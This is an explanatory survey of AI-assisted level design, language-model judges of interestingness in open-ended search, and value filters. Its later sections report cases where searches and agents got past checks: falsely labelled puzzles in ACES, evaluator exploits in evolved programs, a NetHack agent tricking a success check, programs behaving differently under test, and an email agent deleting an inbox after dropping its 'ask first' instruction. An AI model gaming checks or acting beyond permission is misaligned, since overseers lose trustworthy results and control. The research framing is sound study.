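In *Baba is Y'all 2.0* (2022), Charity, Dave and colleagues rebuilt the site to make it easier to switch between drawing levels and evolving them, and tested it with 76 people. Each person had to play an existing level, then make and submit a new one.

### How often people ignored the suggestions

The next table includes a study of the Evolutionary Dungeon Designer by Alvarez and Font (2020), in *Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution*.

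| Tool and study | People | Task | Use of the program's designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Sketchbook, Liapis and colleagues | 5 professionals | Use the tool as they liked | 22 suggestions accepted in 24 sessions, none in 9 of them |
| Evolutionary Dungeon Designer, Alvarez and Font | 15 game-design students | Make a dungeon | 43 suggestions accepted, 105 rooms made |
| Baba is Y'all, first version, Charity and colleagues | Visitors in the first 32 hours, 18 with accounts | None set | 35 of 58 levels mixed, 11 by the program alone |
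| Baba is Y'all, second version, Charity and colleagues | 76 recruits | Play a level, then make one | 27% of levels mixed, 71% by hand alone |

The share of mixed levels on Baba is Y'all fell from 60 to 27 percent after the redesign, which Charity and colleagues found disappointing. But the first visitors came out of curiosity, while the later ones could earn a $10 gift card for submitting a level and mostly had never played the game. For them, drawing something simple by hand was probably the quickest way to finish.

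About 59 percent of the same people used the automatic solver to test their own levels, while 28 percent used the evolutionary program to edit them. Only 7 percent started from one of the site's unfilled combinations, so the archive's gaps had little influence on them.

In all these tools, nothing enters the finished level unless the designer accepts it, but she has less control over what the program offers. Designers who tested earlier versions of the Evolutionary Dungeon Designer complained that it didn't understand their intentions or preserve their custom work, and the lock was a response to these complaints. Charity and colleagues suspect that their evolutionary program also discouraged users by destroying structures the users were still building.

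People may want to adjust a design directly as well as choose among alternatives. *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) tested a neural network that turns lists of numbers into levels. The study's 22 participants slightly preferred exploring the network's range of levels directly to breeding levels, and most preferred having both options.

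### Did the suggestions help?

None of the studies in the table had a control group. *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Procedural Level Design Tools using a Triple-Blind Mixed-Method User Study* (Walton, Rahat and Stovold, 2020) reports a randomized comparison in which 24 people each made five small dungeon levels. After the first level, the tool showed eight suggestions at a time, which people could edit, like or keep. For 14 of the participants, an evolutionary search matched the suggestions to levels they had drawn or liked, using 31 measures such as path length and symmetry. The other 10 got random levels. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was in which group until after the analysis.

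People given evolved suggestions made an average of 14.8 edits to each level they kept, compared with 4.1 for people given random ones. After reading the participants' comments, Walton and colleagues concluded that the evolved group was more engaged, though they had first thought the extra edits meant the evolved suggestions were bad. Both explanations may be partly right, since two people in the evolved group said they had to change the suggestions significantly and nobody in the random group said this.

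Seven of the 14 people who got evolved suggestions said the tool had affected how they designed, compared with two of the 10 who got random ones. But three of the 10 people with random suggestions called the tool useful, compared with two of the 14 with evolved ones. Almost any suggestion may be enough to get someone thinking, although the groups are too small to be sure.

It is also unclear whether suggestions widened the range of people's work. Three people in the evolved group and nobody in the random group said they had aimed for variety, a difference that could easily be chance. A search that imitates levels someone has already liked could equally narrow their range, and two people complained that the evolved suggestions weren't varied enough. In the second Baba study, mixed levels used an average of 2.76 rules and handmade levels 2.54, a negligible difference given how much levels varied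 within each group. *Mixed-initiative co-creativity* claims that tools such as Sentient Sketchbook foster human creativity. The participant who felt pushed to new places supports this, but people accepted no suggestions in nine sessions, so the effect is far from automatic.

### Modeling the designer

If people ignore suggestions because they don't fit, a model of the designer might produce better ones. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, in *Designer Modeling for Sentient Sketchbook*, proposed three such models. The first learns her general style. It gives each property n of a map a weight wₙ, and when she accepts a suggestion it applies the rule

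wₙ ← wₙ + 0.01 × (score of the accepted map − average score of the others).

If the accepted map scores 0.7 for exploration and the others average 0.4, the weight for exploration rises by 0.003. The program repeats the update until the accepted map ranks first or the program reaches a limit. The second model applies the same rule after every edit, assuming the designer prefers the new version of the map to the previous one. The third model checks her drawing for symmetry and, if it finds enough, makes every suggestion symmetrical in the same way.

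The style model was tested on three artificial designers with preset tastes, including one whose taste changed halfway through. One version of the model initially assumed that designers want high scores on every property. It learned quickly when that was true, but when an artificial designer wanted resources to be unsafe, the model's suggestions at first moved in the wrong direction.

For the other two models, they replayed three of the earlier professionals' sessions. In one session, the second model's weights swung so much that the search would have tried to maximize a property after one edit and minimize it after the next. In another, the third model detected left-right symmetry because the designer had finished only the top row, then switched to a different symmetry a few edits later. In a live session, it would have imposed left-right symmetry on every suggestion until that switch.

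Alvarez and Font did test a preference model with people. Whenever a designer accepted a room from the grid, the program gave that room a preference of 1.0 and gave other rooms 0.2 less for each step away from it. The program trained a small neural network on these values and used the network's predictions as part of the quality score. The predictions' weight in the score was the network's confidence times its accuracy on test rooms, up to a maximum of 0.5. With a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.4, the predictions would count for 36 percent of the score.

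The 15 students accepted about three suggestions each, too few for Alvarez and Font to draw conclusions. Alvarez and Font suggest several reasons for the model's low and unstable accuracy. Two rooms that differ by one tile can lie far apart in the grid and so get very different preferences. A neighboring room's preference can drop from 0.8 to 0 when the designer swaps a dimension, although her taste hasn't changed. The students also treated suggestions as steps toward a finished room, so accepting one didn't mean they liked it as it was.

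Novices also change their aims quickly, so a model of one designer is often out of date. Alvarez and Font propose building fixed models from groups of similar designers and switching each designer between them as her work changes. This would give each model more data, but it would also steer her toward what similar designers have already made.

### Tools with language models

Newer tools let people ask for changes in words. *Real-Time World Crafting* (2025) uses language models to turn players' descriptions into game behaviors rather than levels. Six players and a language model rated the results. Their ratings correlated weakly on how well the results followed instructions (0.34) and how well they matched the creative idea (0.37), but not significantly on emergence, which for players meant a feeling of surprise. Players were often more lenient than the model and enjoyed some results that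 weren't what they had asked for.

*Comparing Experiences of Speech-Driven Game Modification* (2026) studies people who change a fighting game by speaking while they play alone, play in pairs or watch in pairs. *LLMs are the Ideal Candidate for Mixed-Initiative Game Design Pillar Workflows* (2026) applies language models earlier in the design process, when a team is working out the few core ideas on which it will base a game.

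Designers can state an intention more naturally in words than as a pair of numerical dimensions. But a designer who asks for one thing and gets it doesn't see the neighboring alternatives she would have seen in a grid, so she may need to know more about what she wants before she starts.

### Why levels are an easy case

Level design suits this kind of sharing because a program can check playability before a person sees anything. The check can still be wrong, as when the Baba solver failed on some levels that their makers could finish in a couple of moves. It can also be too narrow, because a map with clear paths can be dull to play. *SuSketch* (2021) therefore uses models to predict the results of simulated games as well as checking paths. For a scientific theory or a large program, there may be no easy test that removes most of the failures before a person reviews them.

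Levels are also small. A designer can compare 25 rooms of 91 tiles at a glance and see what a suggestion would change in her own. With 25 versions of a long program, she would have to rely on summaries and accept a version more on trust. Mistakes are harmless too, as they were on Picbreeder. A bad choice in a level editor wastes a few minutes, so she can experiment freely.

Some features could still carry over to open-ended search, such as locking the parts that must not change and switching dimensions without losing the archive. But the evidence comes from short sessions in which the designer supplied much of the novelty. When the Evolutionary Dungeon Designer ran with a fixed target room and no designer, it found considerably fewer new rooms after about 1,000 generations. A designer who keeps redrawing the target might prolong the search until she runs out of new ideas.

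## Can an AI model stand in for human judgment of what is interesting?

People who steer a search eventually get tired or run out of ideas, so several research groups have a model choose instead. This model, called an interestingness judge, decides which artifacts are interesting enough to pursue. It is usually a language model or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Unlike a surrogate model, it can start without a record of anyone's choices, because it has learned from a huge amount of human writing, some of it about what people find interesting or dull.

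### Choosing tasks for an agent

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a judge to choose which tasks an agent should practice. Earlier programs often chose by learning progress, the recent change in how often the agent succeeds at a task. This rules out tasks that are too easy or too hard, but an agent can make progress forever on trivial variations, such as laying out silverware in slightly different ways. OMNI adds a judge to the loop:

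1. The program regularly tests the agent on every task. It keeps a running average of the success rate and a second average that reacts more slowly, and bases its estimate of learning progress on the gap between them.
2. It gives each task a weight that rises with learning progress.
3. A language model reads which tasks the agent already does well and labels the others interesting or boring.
4. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. It then picks tasks at random in proportion to their weights, and the agent practices them.

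Suppose the agent can already collect wood. Based on learning progress alone, "collect five pieces of wood" and "collect six pieces of wood" each have a weight of 0.4 and "make a pickaxe" has 0.2, so the agent would spend 20 percent of its practice on the pickaxe. If the judge labels both wood tasks boring, their weights fall to 0.0004 each, and the agent would spend 99.6 percent of its practice on the pickaxe.

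The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues picked 15 tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring ones that differed from these only in a number, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also tried BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 invented the tasks. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time, or 60 percent in the kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

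| World | Random tasks | Learning progress only | Learning progress and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the judge helped the agent learn more of both the interesting and the boring tasks, although it steered practice away from the boring ones. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the two comparison methods drew on randomly generated tasks, which were often too difficult. GPT-4 may have helped as much by proposing easier tasks as by proposing more interesting ones.

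Zhang and colleagues also compared the judge with an ideal one that always gave the labels they considered correct, and the agents learned almost equally well with both. But they had decided in advance what counted as interesting, and no independent group rated the tasks. It is also much easier to notice that "collect seven pieces of wood" repeats an earlier task than to decide which of two new ideas is worth pursuing.

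### Inventing the worlds as well

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models invent the worlds too. A model reads a few related tasks from an archive of successes and failures and proposes a new one. A model then writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. A second check compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if the difference isn't interesting. If the task passes, an agent trains on it, starting from what an earlier agent learned on a similar task. If the agent fails, the model revises the task a limited number of times, and the program records it as a failure if the agent still doesn't succeed.

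In one long run, Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed that agents could learn every task. Over 200 rounds, the tasks came to include kicking balls at moving targets, fetching objects from other floors of a building, and clearing debris from a construction site while avoiding a bulldozer.

In shorter runs with real training, the archive of failures also influenced which tasks were generated next. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks no longer involved pushing anything. This kept the tasks learnable, but it also ended a line of search because of one failed task. The second check rejected only one task in that run, while agents learned 16 and failed at 6.

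Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one that had no archive and one that had no judge. The full system's tasks were significantly more varied, as measured by plotting them as points on a map and counting the cells they filled. It also produced significantly more tasks that were new, learnable and interesting. But a model decided which tasks counted as interesting, so this second result partly measures whether one model rates a similar model's proposals as interesting. In a user study, fifty people judged whether the agent had completed its task, but not whether the task was interesting. They agreed with the automatic test 72.7 percent of the time.

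### Vision-language models as Picbreeder users

Earle and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing Picbreeder's users with vision-language models. They could compare the results with thousands of pictures that people had published there.

At the start of each session, the model saw 100 pictures from a shared archive and either branched from one or started from scratch. It then chose parents from a screen of 15 pictures, saw their offspring, and repeated this for 20 generations before publishing one picture. A run lasted 2,000 sessions, or about 40,000 screens and 600,000 pictures, and Earle and colleagues repeated each setting with six random seeds. Fresh copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5.

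The conditions differed from the original in two important ways. Earle and colleagues fixed the session length because models that could choose when to stop published almost at once, often with only minor variations. They also told the model to evolve pictures that "resemble familiar real-world objects", which gave the search a broad goal that the original lacked.

The comparison uses three measures, all based on software that turns pictures or words into lists of numbers so that similar things get similar lists.

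Visual coverage measures how widely an archive spreads. A program picks 100 pictures that are far apart, draws a sphere of the same size around each, and enlarges the spheres until they contain the whole archive. The final radius is the score. Suppose four pictures lie on a line at 0, 1, 9 and 10, and the program picks only two, those at 0 and 10. A radius of 1 covers all four. Fifty more copies of the picture at 1 would leave the score unchanged, but one new picture at 5 would raise the score to 5. The measure doesn't penalize repetition, and a few unusual pictures can raise the score a lot.

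Semantic coverage does the same with one-sentence captions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for every picture. Semantic recall finds the picture in the archive that best matches each of 1,824 object names, then averages how good those matches are.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the default selector, and at each step it could see the current screen and the one before.

| Who selected | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
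|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with a 25% chance of a random action at each step | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model that saw the previous ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

The second row shows that the default model's choices added little more variety than random choice did. People beat random choice by 0.069 on visual coverage, and the model beat it by 0.002. On semantic coverage, the margins were 0.038 and 0.004. The model came much closer to people on recall, where the margins were 0.009 and 0.007. It selected recognizable things, as instructed, but many of its pictures were near-duplicates, with dozens of insignificant variations on the same fox or fishbone.

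The ancestry of the pictures also differed. The published ancestors of one human-bred car included a face, an eye and a frog. The model's car descended from pictures it had titled "Chrome Bird", "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View" and "Vintage Hood Ornament", so it stayed close to the theme of cars once it had reached it. The model also kept branching from the same few pictures, even when Earle and colleagues randomized every choice within a session and let it choose only where to start.

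### Soda cans and personalities

The model still repeated itself when it had a longer memory of ten steps, filling several archives with nearly photographic pictures of soda-can lids. Earle and colleagues suggest that it was reinforcing aims it had set itself earlier in the session. In a replay of one such run on the project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), every picture on the top-rated list is a can lid with a perfect score of 5. The copies of the model that gave these ratings had no memory of the sessions, but lacking that memory was not enough to give them a different taste.

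When the model had memory of the whole session, semantic coverage rose back to 0.697 and visual coverage to 0.595. But Earle and colleagues had also told the model in this setting to explain how its picture differed from others in the archive, and that instruction may have caused the increase.

They also tried giving the model a personality for each session, chosen at random from up to 1,000 short descriptions written by a language model. One personality acted like a bored teenager, and another looked for "the visual equivalent of the smell of cinnamon". With only ten personalities, each tended to stay in its own part of the archive, and one that looked for the color of terracotta published many nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000, the 100 pictures offered in a session rarely included that personality's favorites, so the model had to build on something else.

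This last setting scored slightly higher than people on semantic coverage, at 0.734 against 0.730. But 10 to 20 percent of its archive was dense, mostly gray patterns that people couldn't interpret and that hardly appeared in the other settings. These patterns may have raised the score a lot, because semantic coverage depends on captions and a model can describe a meaningless pattern in many different ways. The captions also came from the same model that had done the selecting. Earle and colleagues liken the patterns to "fooling" images, which a network labels confidently although people see nothing in them.

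More recent models weren't necessarily better. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often returned to mushroom shapes. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, tended toward fine-grained noise, and two open Qwen models collapsed into it completely.

Flash-Lite did evolve a skull, though a cruder one than Picbreeder's. Earle and colleagues varied the weights in its network one at a time, as Kumar and colleagues had done with the human-bred skull. Most of the resulting pictures changed smoothly and still looked like skulls, unlike those from the network trained by gradient descent. But no single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye. The network's structure thus seems to lie between those of the human-bred and gradient-trained networks. However, this is only one skull, and the gradient-trained network differed in its training method as well as in who or what selected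 the pictures. The order may therefore come from evolution in small steps and owe little to the model's judgment.

There is also only one human archive, and nobody knows how much a second would differ from it. No people rated the models' archives, so the scores measure range and recognizability, and interest only indirectly.

### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Mathematics offers another large record of what people chose. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) studies Mathlib, a library of computer-checked proofs. People single out some of its 237,115 hand-written theorems in different ways. Contributors list the main results at the top of many files, curators put theorems on lists of famous or standard results, and some theorems have names, such as Fermat's little theorem.

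Gangloff had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate from 0 to 9 how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. He did not give it the theorems' names. He compared the language model with a simple statistical model that used measurable features, such as the length of the statement and the proof, the length of the chain of earlier results behind the proof, and the number of subfields it draws on.

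The score is the probability that a method ranks a theorem people singled out above another theorem from the same subfield that they didn't. Suppose a method rates two singled-out theorems 8 and 5, and three others 6, 4 and 2. Of the six pairs, only the 5 and the 6 are in the wrong order, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
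|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge and features together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features had an advantage here because they included information about the proof. When Gangloff also showed the judge the proof, the judge did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists, where it helps to know which results people traditionally teach. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, so each captures something the other misses. The judge was a fairly small model from 2024, and a current one might do better.

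When interesting artifacts are rare, even a score of about 0.8 leaves a lot of sorting. Only 3,205 of the theorems, or 1.4 percent, are main results. If the ratings of main results and of other theorems follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with a score of 0.78 that keeps 70 percent of the main results will also keep about 28 percent of the others. Only about one in 30 of the theorems it keeps would be a main result.

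Gangloff also tested how far the three groups share a taste by comparing one set of feature weights fitted to all of them with weights fitted to each group separately. For main results, the common weights score 0.758 and the separate ones 0.783. Guessing scores 0.5, so the common weights keep 91 percent of the separate weights' gain over guessing (0.258 of 0.283). For curated lists and named theorems they keep 99 and 98 percent. All three groups tend to favor short statements with long proofs, especially proofs that build on a deep chain of results from several subfields. Subfields showed no distinct tastes, but individual authors of research papers did show small, stable differences in taste.

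These percentages describe the part of people's choices that the features can predict. If mathematicians disagree about something the features don't measure, such as elegance, the disagreement won't show up in the percentages. Gangloff also notes that agreement among people with a similar education may reflect shared values they have learned.

Selection is an imperfect sign of interest in other ways too. A famous author's result gets more attention than an equally good one by someone unknown. A theorem may be on a syllabus because it is easy to teach, and a fascinating lemma may go unnoticed in a paper that few people read. Gangloff argues that these distortions affect different groups, so a pattern common to all three probably has another cause. This is persuasive, but someone had already thought each theorem in Mathlib worth including. A search would also have to reject theorems that nobody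 would bother to write down.

Two further tests come closer to what an open-ended search needs. In the first, a language model wrote duller variants of 1,467 selected theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. With trivial variants excluded, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45 percent of groups, compared with 26 percent for a random choice. The features reached 62 percent, but only with help from the text before each theorem in its file, which people had written to lead up to it. A search mostly makes altered copies of what it already has, so it would constantly have to make this kind of comparison.

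In the second test, the judge scored only 0.549 at identifying the main definitions, while a measure of how much later work used each definition scored 0.677. Mathematicians seem to value definitions, like stepping stones, for what they make possible, and the judge could hardly recognize that from the definition itself.

### Rewarding surprise

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, avoid asking the model what is interesting and reward a change in its beliefs. Their program explores a dataset by proposing hypotheses, writing code to test them and using the results to propose more. It asks a language model 30 times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. The model's belief at each stage is

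(1 + number of yes answers) / (2 + number of answers),

where the second stage counts both rounds. The program earns a reward if the belief moves from one side of 0.5 to the other.

Suppose the model answers yes 24 times out of 30 before the test, so its belief is 25/32, or 0.78. If it answers yes only 3 times out of 30 afterwards, the total is 27 out of 60 and its belief falls to 28/62, or 0.45, so the result counts as surprising. If it answers yes 10 times out of 30 afterwards, its belief falls to 35/62, or 0.56, and there is no reward, although two-thirds of the later answers were no.

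The program builds a tree of hypotheses and divides its effort between branches that have produced many surprises and branches it has hardly explored. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, it found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other search methods.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field to assess hypotheses from four datasets, with three people assessing each hypothesis. For comparison, they included hypotheses from searches that rewarded the model for saying that a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

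| What the search rewarded | Share that surprised people | People's average rating of interest, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 67% | 0.73 |
| Model calls it surprising | 11% | 0.76 |
| Model calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 |
| Model calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 |

When the program measured surprise as a change in the model's belief, the results often matched what people found surprising, but asking the model whether something was surprising worked very badly. That fits Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection that a language model has no special insight into what it could still learn.

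The ratings of interest are almost identical in all four rows, even though some searches produced hypotheses that surprised people far more often. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest is too vague to be a useful reward. But the four searches may have produced about equally interesting hypotheses, or the raters may not have taken long enough to tell them apart. The median rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses.

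The raters were "experts" only in a broad sense, since an engineer might assess a claim about fish or mortgages. Among those who knew the subject well, the share was still 62 percent. The survey asked how strongly people believed each hypothesis, so "surprised" presumably means that the result contradicted their belief. A mistake in the analysis can also produce a surprise, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that language models sometimes refer to variables that aren't in the data. In spot checks on one dataset, about 98 percent of the experiments were valid, but a search that rewards surprise may favor the invalid ones.

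### Where stand-ins agree with people, and where they narrow the search

A judge can agree with people about most single artifacts and still take a search somewhere they wouldn't have gone, because small preferences compound. If an archive starts with equal numbers of animals and soda cans, and a judge's mild preference gives cans 1.5 times as many offspring, there will be about 58 cans for every animal after ten generations. One person with this preference would have the same effect, but on Picbreeder someone else could keep breeding animals. A single model has much the same preferences in all 2,000 sessions. Scores like Gangloff's, which come from comparing pairs of finished theorems, can't reveal this narrowing.

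AI judges seem most reliable at spotting obvious repetition and recognizing things that people already have names for. They are much weaker on artifacts whose value depends on what comes later, which are the most important ones for an open-ended search to keep. A program could therefore use a judge to remove obvious repeats and leave some of the remaining choices to people or to chance. In the Picbreeder experiment, a model with a 25 percent chance of taking a random action at each step did better than the default model on all three measures, although its pictures were somewhat less refined.

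Neither OMNI system checks whether people can still understand how the agent solves its tasks, because both use "learnable" to mean learnable by the agent in training.

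## Do value filters hold when a search presses against them?

A value filter is a rule or learned classifier that keeps unacceptable artifacts out of a search's archive. It differs from an interestingness judge, which determines what the search should pursue. A filter can check properties that a simple minimal criterion can't, such as whether a program solves its problem honestly.

### A filtered archive

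The filter adds one check to the usual loop before a new artifact enters the archive, and only artifacts that pass can become parents. The check can be a hand-written rule, such as one that rejects any program that opens a network connection. It can also be a classifier that estimates the probability that an artifact is unacceptable, in which case the designer picks a cutoff. A language model can also judge the artifact against a list of written principles.

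*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a filter built into Vesper, a system in which AI coding agents evolve programs. After a program gets its score, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits a flaw in the scoring. Vesper bars programs that exploit the scoring from becoming parents, because a single one with an inflated score could otherwise spread its exploit through the whole population.

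*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) describes a system for tasks that have no objective score. It breaks the task into written requirements, which serve as a "constitution" for a language model that judges the candidates, and selects candidates based on its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues use a softer filter in OMNI, where boring tasks keep a thousandth of their weight. That suits matters of taste, where a wrong rejection shouldn't be final, but it would be a poor way to exclude anything dangerous.

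These systems screen for cheating, quality or interest. Screening an open-ended search's artifacts for harm to people is still only a proposal by Sheth and colleagues. They also cite an incident that shows a risk of relying on written principles. A user had told an AI agent to ask before acting on her email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that condensed it dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting her inbox. A filter is probably safer if it receives its principles again for each artifact and runs outside the system it checks.

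### Why a search is a hard test

Like a surrogate model, a learned filter is least reliable on artifacts unlike its training data, which is where a search for novelty is meant to go. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell oranges from grapes by diameter alone. The oranges in its training data measure about 7 cm and the grapes about 2 cm, and it computes

P(orange) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(d − 4.5))),

where d is the diameter in centimeters. A real orange gets 99.3 percent. A ball 30 cm across gets more than 99.99 percent, although nothing like it was in the training data. A search for the most convincing orange will therefore make larger and larger balls, and no test on real fruit would have revealed the problem.

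How often a judge errs also depends on which search method produced the outputs it scores. In the tests for *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, people's ratings of texts generally rose with the language model's quality scores, but the model overrated more texts from some search methods than from others.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave the classic demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their search algorithm, MAP-Elites, had one cell for each category and used the classifier's confidence as the score. An altered image could replace the best image so far in any category where it scored higher. The researchers hoped to get recognizable pictures.

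The search created images either by changing individual pixels or by evolving CPPNs, the small networks that draw Picbreeder's pictures. Both methods were also run against a simpler classifier for handwritten digits.

| Classifier | How the search drew images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Individual pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | CPPNs | 200 | 99.99% |
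| ImageNet | Individual pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | CPPNs | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The pixel images looked like television static, yet in 45 of the ImageNet categories the classifier was at least 99 percent confident that they showed a real object. The CPPN images were regular patterns. The classifier was 99.99 percent confident about many of them, but a person who didn't already know the category would not have guessed it.

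Once people know the category, they can often see which features made the classifier confident. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. The search only had to produce features that set a category apart from the other 999, not a whole object. Many images repeated one feature. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the confidence often dropped a little, so it seems to have depended on how many features were present and not on how they fit together.

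Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is similar to the example of the oranges. A classifier of this type learns only the boundaries between categories, so each category includes a vast region that contains no training images. They suggest that a model that also estimated how likely an image was to occur could give less weight to its classifications of unlikely images. They couldn't test this because such models didn't yet work well on images of that size. The drawback for open-ended search is that an artifact unlike anything in the training data may be either a fooling image or the kind of discovery the search is for.

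### Recognizable images from the same kind of classifier

The same three researchers also built the Innovation Engine, a system meant to produce interesting pictures automatically. As Lehman, Risi and Clune describe it in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, it too evolved CPPN images with MAP-Elites, using the same 1,000 categories and a classifier's confidence as the score. Many of its pictures resembled real objects, and the work won an award at a competitive university art show.

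One project became known for nonsense and the other for art partly because of how the images were drawn and partly because of what people asked of them. Neither the classifier nor the search algorithm explains the difference. CPPNs favor symmetry and repetition, which real objects also have, while changing individual pixels leads to static. An image fails as a picture of a bagel if people have to name it without help and nobody can, but it may succeed if they only have to see the bagel after reading the label. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some of their images pass this second test, including a bagel, a strawberry and a ski mask. High confidence was a sign of some resemblance, but a person still had to separate the good pictures from patches of texture.

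Lehman and colleagues made high scores harder to achieve by evolving three-dimensional objects, rendering each from six angles and multiplying the classifier's six confidences. An object that scores 0.9 from five angles and 0.01 from the sixth has a higher average than one that scores 0.7 from all six (0.75 against 0.70), but a much lower product (0.006 against 0.12). Multiplying therefore penalizes objects that exploit the classifier from only some angles.

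Twenty-three people then ranked sets of three objects by how closely each resembled a named category. They ranked objects that the classifier had labeled with high or moderate confidence significantly above an object evolved for another category. This test was fairly easy, because people knew the category and the questions came only from categories where the search had gone well. The researchers also had some objects 3D-printed and showed the classifier photographs of them. It recognized the starfish, but its first guess for the hammerhead shark was a hammer.

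These classifiers are over ten years old, but the uninterpretable gray patterns in the 2026 Picbreeder replication suggest that newer models have similar weaknesses.

### How a few misses can multiply

A filter's error rate is a poor guide to what happens once the search can build new candidates from those the filter wrongly passed. In a purely illustrative example, a search produces 1,000,000 candidates, of which 2 percent are unacceptable. The filter stops 99 percent of these and passes 90 percent of the rest.

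| | Candidates | Admitted to the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 20,000 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 980,000 | 882,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 882,200 |

Only about 1 in 4,400 of the admitted artifacts is bad. That would be excellent for a spam filter, because a missed message has no descendants. In an archive, each of the 200 can become a parent, and its line grows on average if

offspring × share inheriting the fault × miss rate > 1.

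Suppose each of the 200 has 30 offspring and half of them inherit the fault. If the filter misses 1 percent of those, as it did before, each parent leaves an average of 30 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.15 faulty offspring that pass, and the bad lines soon die out. But the offspring resemble a parent that the filter has already missed, so it will probably miss them more often. At a miss rate of 10 percent, the average is 30 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.5, and after ten generations the 200 would have become about 11,500.

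The condition concerns the number of bad artifacts, not their share of the archive. Acceptable artifacts multiply too, often faster, so a bad line can grow while its share shrinks. It takes over only if its fault also gives it more surviving offspring than its competitors have, as an inflated score would. But its share hardly matters if a single artifact, such as the design for a dangerous virus, could do the damage.

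### Searches that got past their checks

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior, most of them from the researchers involved. One concerns ACES, which uses a form of MAP-Elites to build an archive of varied programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution. A second reads the code and labels the skills it requires, and these labels determine which cell of the archive the puzzle goes into. In one experiment, which began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments listing skills the code didn't use, and the second model copied them into its labels. Most of the cells filled up, so the archive looked diverse, but it consisted largely of simple scripts with false labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

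Searches for scientific and technical code have similar problems. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two exploits in one project, which evolved programs that decide what a language model should drop from its working memory. The evaluator didn't check that a program kept exactly as many entries as the memory budget allowed, and an evolved program exploited this. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and retested them. In a large run, the program from iteration 1,264 also turned out to be an exploit, so they rejected it and reported the program from iteration 1,073, which the search had already discarded.

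Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that learned by trial and error to play NetHack, a dungeon game. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The program that checked for success counted an unprecedented 40 percent of its attempts as successful, although the agent never left the first level. The agent killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters change their appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, the program accepted it. Earlier agents had faced the same check without finding this trick. A filter that has held so far may therefore fail when someone improves the search. Similarly, Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models produced exploits at higher rates in program search.

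An older case in the same collection, from 2001, involved a filter in the strict sense. Researchers were evolving self-copying programs and wanted to block any mutation that made copying faster. They tested every mutant in isolation and discarded those that copied faster than their parents. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else. This required no planning, since any mutant that happened to be slow in the test and fast outside it would pass the filter and then outbreed the others.

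### Several judges

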